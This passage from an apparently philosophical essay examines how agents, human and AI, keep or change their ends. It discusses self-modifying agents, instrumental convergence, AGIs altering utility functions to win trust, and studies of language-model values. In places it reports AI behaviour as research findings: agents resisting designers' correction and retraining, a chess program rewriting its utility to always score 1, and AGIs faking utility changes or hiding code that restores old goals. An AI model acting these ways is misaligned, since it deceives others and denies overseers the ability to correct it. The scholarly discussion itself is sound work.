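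*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) works out when such an argument holds. In its model, each action can also change the policy or utility function the agent uses next. The paper compares three types of agent that differ in how they evaluate the future.

| Type of agent | Which utility function it uses to judge the future | Which policy it expects to follow |
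|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Its present one, though the result is the same with its future one |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present one |
| Realistic | Its present one | The one it will have then |

A hedonistic agent does best by adopting a utility function that gives everything the maximum score of 1. With a discount factor γ, its total is then 1 + γ + γ² + ..., or 1/(1 − γ), which is the highest possible. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Winning or losing then makes no difference to the program's utility.

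If Ada were an ignorant agent, she would expect to make the journey whether or not she took the pill. She would therefore see no difference between taking it and leaving it, and might take it by accident. A realistic agent foresees how the change will affect its behaviour and judges the result by its present utility function:

value(action and new policy) = expected value of [present utility of the next step + γ × present utility of what follows under the new policy]

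Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every later policy it adopts will also be optimal by its original utility function in the situations it reaches. The agent may still rewrite itself, for example to compute faster, but the changes will be harmless by its original standards. Bill Hibbard had already shown that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. The new proof covers all optimal policies, including those that choose at random between equally good actions.

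The proof doesn't show that those original standards are good. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct a mistake in its utility function. If learning works by replacing the utility function, the agent will also want to stop learning. Dewey's value learner avoids this problem because its rule stays the same. It always serves whichever utility function the evidence supports, and learning changes only its credences.

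The proof also assumes that utility doesn't depend on the modifications themselves. This excludes agents who care about which desires they have, as people often do. If Dora wanted to be loyal as well as to keep her money, she might take the pill. Bostrom allows for this with the example of an agent whose final goal is to become someone motivated by compassion.

### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, object that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep a goal, even though keeping it usually helps the agent achieve it. They argue that an agent who drops a goal doesn't, by doing so, fail to take a required means to any goal it has. They distinguish instrumental rationality, which they call means-rationality, from ends-rationality, which is choosing ends for good reasons. Bostrom's thesis relies only on means-rationality,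 so its defenders can't answer that the agent had good reasons to keep its goal.

Suppose that on Monday Ada wants to keep her promise, but knows she will have stopped caring by Tuesday morning unless she rereads Ben's letters. She doesn't reread them, and on Tuesday she stays at home. By then she no longer wants to keep the promise, so she isn't neglecting the means to one of her ends. On Monday she did want to keep it, but she wasn't yet due to travel. So it is hard to say when she was instrumentally irrational. Many philosophers accept that someone who has an end but hasn't taken the means can become consistent either by taking the means or by giving up the end.

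The obvious reply is that she was irrational on Monday, because she knew she had to reread the letters to get the ashes to the village. One critic made this point with the example of Marian, who needs two days to paint a wall blue and will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button.

Southan and his co-authors answer that an end is an unusual kind of means. Ada would be irrational to throw away her passport on Monday, because on Tuesday she would be unable to do something she still wanted to do. If she loses the end itself, she is never failing at something she wants. The critic responds that instrumental irrationality is not taking the necessary means, whether or not the agent later experiences a failure. The critic seems right. Someone who has to catch an early train and deliberately doesn't set an alarm is already irrational at bedtime, even if she dies in the night and never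 misses the train.

The critic's reply is even stronger if Ada maximises expected utility. On Monday she ranks whole histories, and she ranks one in which she stops caring and leaves the ashes at home below one in which she makes the journey, because in the first she breaks her promise. She would be indifferent to losing the end only if her desire to keep the promise were conditional on still caring about it, as our desire for an evening walk is conditional on still feeling like one.

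The disagreement is therefore partly about what it means to have an end. If having an end means only that the agent now intends to bring something about, without ranking futures in which it no longer has that intention, then dropping the end may not violate any rule of instrumental rationality. Realistic agents rank those futures by their present utilities, so the timing problem doesn't undermine what Everitt and colleagues proved.

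Even if Ada isn't irrational on either day, we might still criticise her behaviour as a whole. Andreou (2023) discusses the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum's idea that someone can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it. This idea may help with the timing problem, though it wasn't a response to it. Suppose Ada books the journey every Monday, stops caring every Friday and cancels, and loses a deposit of 100 each time. After two years she has lost 10,400, and the urn is still in her flat. Something has gone wrong with her pursuit of her ends, even if we can't identify the day it happened.

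*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) lists the timing problem among several objections to instrumental convergence and argues that agents with several goals raise another difficulty. Even if survival would help an agent achieve one goal, we can't conclude that the agent will pursue survival without knowing its other goals and how much they matter. A similar point applies to goal preservation. A surgeon whose grief for Ben makes her hands shake might choose to care less about him if her patients matter more to her than he does.

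### When it pays to take on a new end

The surgeon's choice doesn't contradict the proof about realistic agents, because that proof assumes that an agent's ends affect the world only through the actions it chooses, and her grief affects her hands directly. An agent's ends can also affect the world directly when other people can see them. Bostrom points out that an agent nobody trusts might adopt keeping its commitments as a final goal and let others verify that it has this goal.

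In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) develop this idea for artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with broad abilities that match or exceed a person's. They say that such a system should change its utility function only if it expects the change to lead to better results as judged by its current one. This will usually require that the system cares how other agents treat it, and that those agents can at least partly observe its utility function.

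A system that changes its behaviour but keeps its old utility function may not get the same benefit. In one of their examples, a system wants Alice to be nice to it and promises her a reward if she is. We can suppose that her being nice adds 100 to the system's utility and giving the reward subtracts 10. Once she has been nice, the system would do better to keep the reward. Alice foresees this, so she is mean, and the system gets 0.

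Now suppose the system visibly changes its utility function so that breaking its word lowers its utility by 20. Under the new function, paying the reward leaves it with 90 and cheating leaves it with 80. Alice can see that it will pay, so she is nice. The system has gained 90 from the change, measured by its old utility function. This resembles Ben's decision to share his water, except that Alice can inspect the system's ends instead of having to judge its character.

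A system that changed in this way might also come to care about promises to the dead. Under its old utility function, it would have reason to make an exception for such promises, since the dead can't reward it for keeping its word. But a dying person deciding whether to help it would look for that exception. Miller and colleagues also expect such systems to prefer utility functions that others can check easily, and "keep every promise" is simpler to check than a rule with exceptions. If the system adopted the simple rule, it would keep even a secret promise like Ada's.

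Miller and colleagues recognise that a system would often gain even more by deceiving other agents. It could pretend to change its utility function, or hide code that later restored the old one. Other agents would therefore look for evidence that was hard to fake. If they couldn't find any, the system would gain less trust by changing its utility function, and so would have less reason to change it.

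Agents can also share ends by agreement. In another example, one system wants paperclips and another wants thumbtacks. They form an alliance, and each gives equal weight to paperclips and thumbtacks. A powerful third system that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its ends. Both give in because they expect enough extra thumbtacks to make up for the lost paperclips. The system that began by wanting paperclips now wants none to exist, although each change was an improvement by the utility function it had at the time. It could have prevented this by making itself strongly averse to any later change that would be worse by its original utility function.

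Miller and colleagues use these cases to distinguish two versions of the orthogonality thesis. In the strong version, more or less any intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal in any environment. They reject this version because a system intelligent enough to see the benefits of changing its goal may not keep the one it started with. In the weak version, for more or less any such pair, there is some environment in which the intelligence and the goal can be combined. Their examples do not refute this version.

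A system far more powerful than everyone else would not need to win their trust, so it would not have this kind of reason to adopt Ada's end. Miller and colleagues think that systems competing fiercely with others of similar strength might abandon almost all their original ends for ones that help them survive. Loyalty to the dead would last under such conditions only if it required very little sacrifice or made allies more willing to trust the system.

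### Reasoning towards a new end

In the examples of agents that change to win trust, the agents adopt new utility functions because doing so serves their old ones. Some philosophers think people can also reach new ends through other kinds of reasoning. A Humean will ask whether an earlier desire actually produced the new end. We can test several accounts by asking how Dora, who cares only about her money, might come to care about a promise to the dead.

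David Schmidtz argued in the 1990s that people can choose ends rationally. He described "maieutic" ends, from the Greek word for midwifery, which we achieve by coming to have other ends. For example, a student may want a career she can devote herself to, and she achieves this by becoming devoted to something such as medicine. Similarly, if Dora wants friends she can be loyal to, she has to become loyal rather than pretend to be, and one of those friends may then ask her to take his ashes home.

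The Humean is right that Dora's new end began with an earlier desire, which we had to add to her love of money. But the new end isn't just a means to satisfying that desire. If she stopped wanting someone to be loyal to, she might still be loyal to the friends she had made. Schmidtz therefore explains how an end can have an instrumental origin and still be an end. His account doesn't show how Dora could have chosen this end if she had wanted only money.

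Henry Richardson argued in 1994 that we can reason about ends by making them more specific. Suppose Dora wants to be loyal to her friends but has never considered whether loyalty continues after they die. She notices that she wouldn't read a dead friend's diary, and that she would be upset if her own friends laughed at her will. She decides that loyalty, best understood given her other commitments, includes keeping promises made to the dying.

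A Humean can say that these other commitments determined the answer. Richardson's defenders can reply that none of them had settled it before Dora thought about it, and that she might have revised some of them instead. This reply works if her ends were indefinite. An agent with a complete utility function over histories would already assign a number to every history in which a friend dies, so it would have nothing to specify. Richardson's account therefore fits people and machines with gaps in their preferences better than it fits an ideal expected-utility maximiser.

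Agnes Callard described a more gradual change in her 2018 book on aspiration. One of her examples is a student who takes a music class to learn to appreciate music more than she can now. The student knows that her present reasons for listening are inadequate, and she hopes to acquire better ones. Callard calls such present reasons "proleptic" because they anticipate a value that the person doesn't yet fully grasp. Dora might travel with Ada for a similar reason, suspecting that she has failed to understand something in the journey.

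A Humean can reply that Dora already wanted to understand it. Callard can answer that this desire was too vague to guide Dora, so she had to let Ada correct her along the way. But the Humean can accept that a vague desire put Dora in a position where her feelings changed. The remaining question is whether that change was a form of reasoning. Dora might later be able to explain what she had misunderstood, for example that she had thought the journey was supposed to comfort Ben. That would be only weak evidence of reasoning, since someone who has joined a cult can also explain how wrong she used to be.

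A realistic agent would find it hard to aspire in Callard's sense, because it judges the future by a utility function that gives the unfamiliar value no weight. An agent uncertain about its own values might do better by treating Ada's conduct as evidence of what is worth wanting, just as a value learner treats it as evidence of what Ada wants. But it would need a rule for interpreting that evidence, and a Humean would say that following this rule was the agent's real end all along.

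Kantian philosophers try to avoid relying on any particular desire. Christine Korsgaard argued in the 1990s that when people act for an end, they treat their choice of it as a reason. This commits them to valuing the capacity to choose ends, both in themselves and in others who have it. Kant wrote that other people's ends must, as far as possible, also be mine. If the argument works, Dora has a reason to help Ada whether or not she likes her. She would be respecting Ada's end, not sharing it in our sense, because she would stop helping if Ada gave it up. Whether she also owes Ben something depends on whether we must respect a choice after the person who made it has died.

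A Humean can deny the first step. Dora may want her money without believing that her choosing it makes it valuable. The pricing program is a clearer case, because it assigns value to revenue but none to the capacity to assign value. Kantians would reply that such a program doesn't deliberate in the relevant sense. That may be true, but it limits the argument to agents who already reflect on their ends in that way. Wright and Sparks don't rely on machines being such agents. They want machines to respond to reasons, but doubt that machines have, or will ever have, the freedom that Kantian autonomy requires.

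None of the four accounts convincingly explains how an agent that wants only money and never questions that end could become loyal. They do describe how someone with vaguer or more varied ends could come to share Ada's. Reasoning may not be needed, since many people learn to honour the dead as children, and a designer could build a similar end into a machine or try to train it to have one.

### What language models appear to value

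Developers train language models on large amounts of text and then adjust their behaviour with further training. They don't write a utility function for the model, so researchers have to infer what it values, if anything, from its answers and actions.

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes described in words. The larger models chose more consistently, and a utility function predicted their choices better. They also tested whether the models treated some states as means. They compared the value a model gave to an early state with the values of the later states it might lead to, weighted by their probabilities, which is how we valued the capital on Ada's journey. The match was closer in more capable models.

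This suggests that the models' answers partly reflect instrumental value, but it doesn't show which outcomes, if any, they value for their own sake. Stated choices may also be unreliable. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that models' answers to surveys of cultural values varied a lot with how the questions were presented. If a change of format can reverse a preference, the original answer is poor evidence of a stable end.

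In *Values in the Wild* (2025), Huang and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, analysed hundreds of thousands of ordinary conversations and identified more than 3,000 values that Claude expressed. Many were practical, such as clarity and professionalism, and they often varied with the task. A model that mentions honesty while giving advice may be treating it as an end or as a way of being useful. To tell the difference, researchers would have to remove the usual benefits of honesty, much as we did with promise-keeping in Ada's case, and see whether the model remained honest.

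Researchers have also reported that some models resist retraining that would change their values, but they disagree about whether the models do this because of the later consequences or because they object to the change itself. These 2025 results all come from models that developers have since replaced, so they may not describe current ones.

Developers have published different intentions. Versions of OpenAI's Model Spec from 2025 say that its assistant should pursue only the goals that follow from its instructions and the document itself, and should not adopt any others, including self-preservation, as ends in themselves. Such an assistant could respect Ada's end by booking the ticket she asks for, without having any end of its own that concerned Ben.

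In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic says it hopes the model will hold good values as its own. It doesn't want Claude to value obedience for its own sake. It hopes Claude will understand why honesty is valuable, but wants Claude to be honest regardless of its reasoning about this. Ada has a similar attitude to her promise, which she keeps even when the usual benefits are missing. But a model could be honest in this way and help Ada with her journey without itself wanting Ben's ashes to reach the village.
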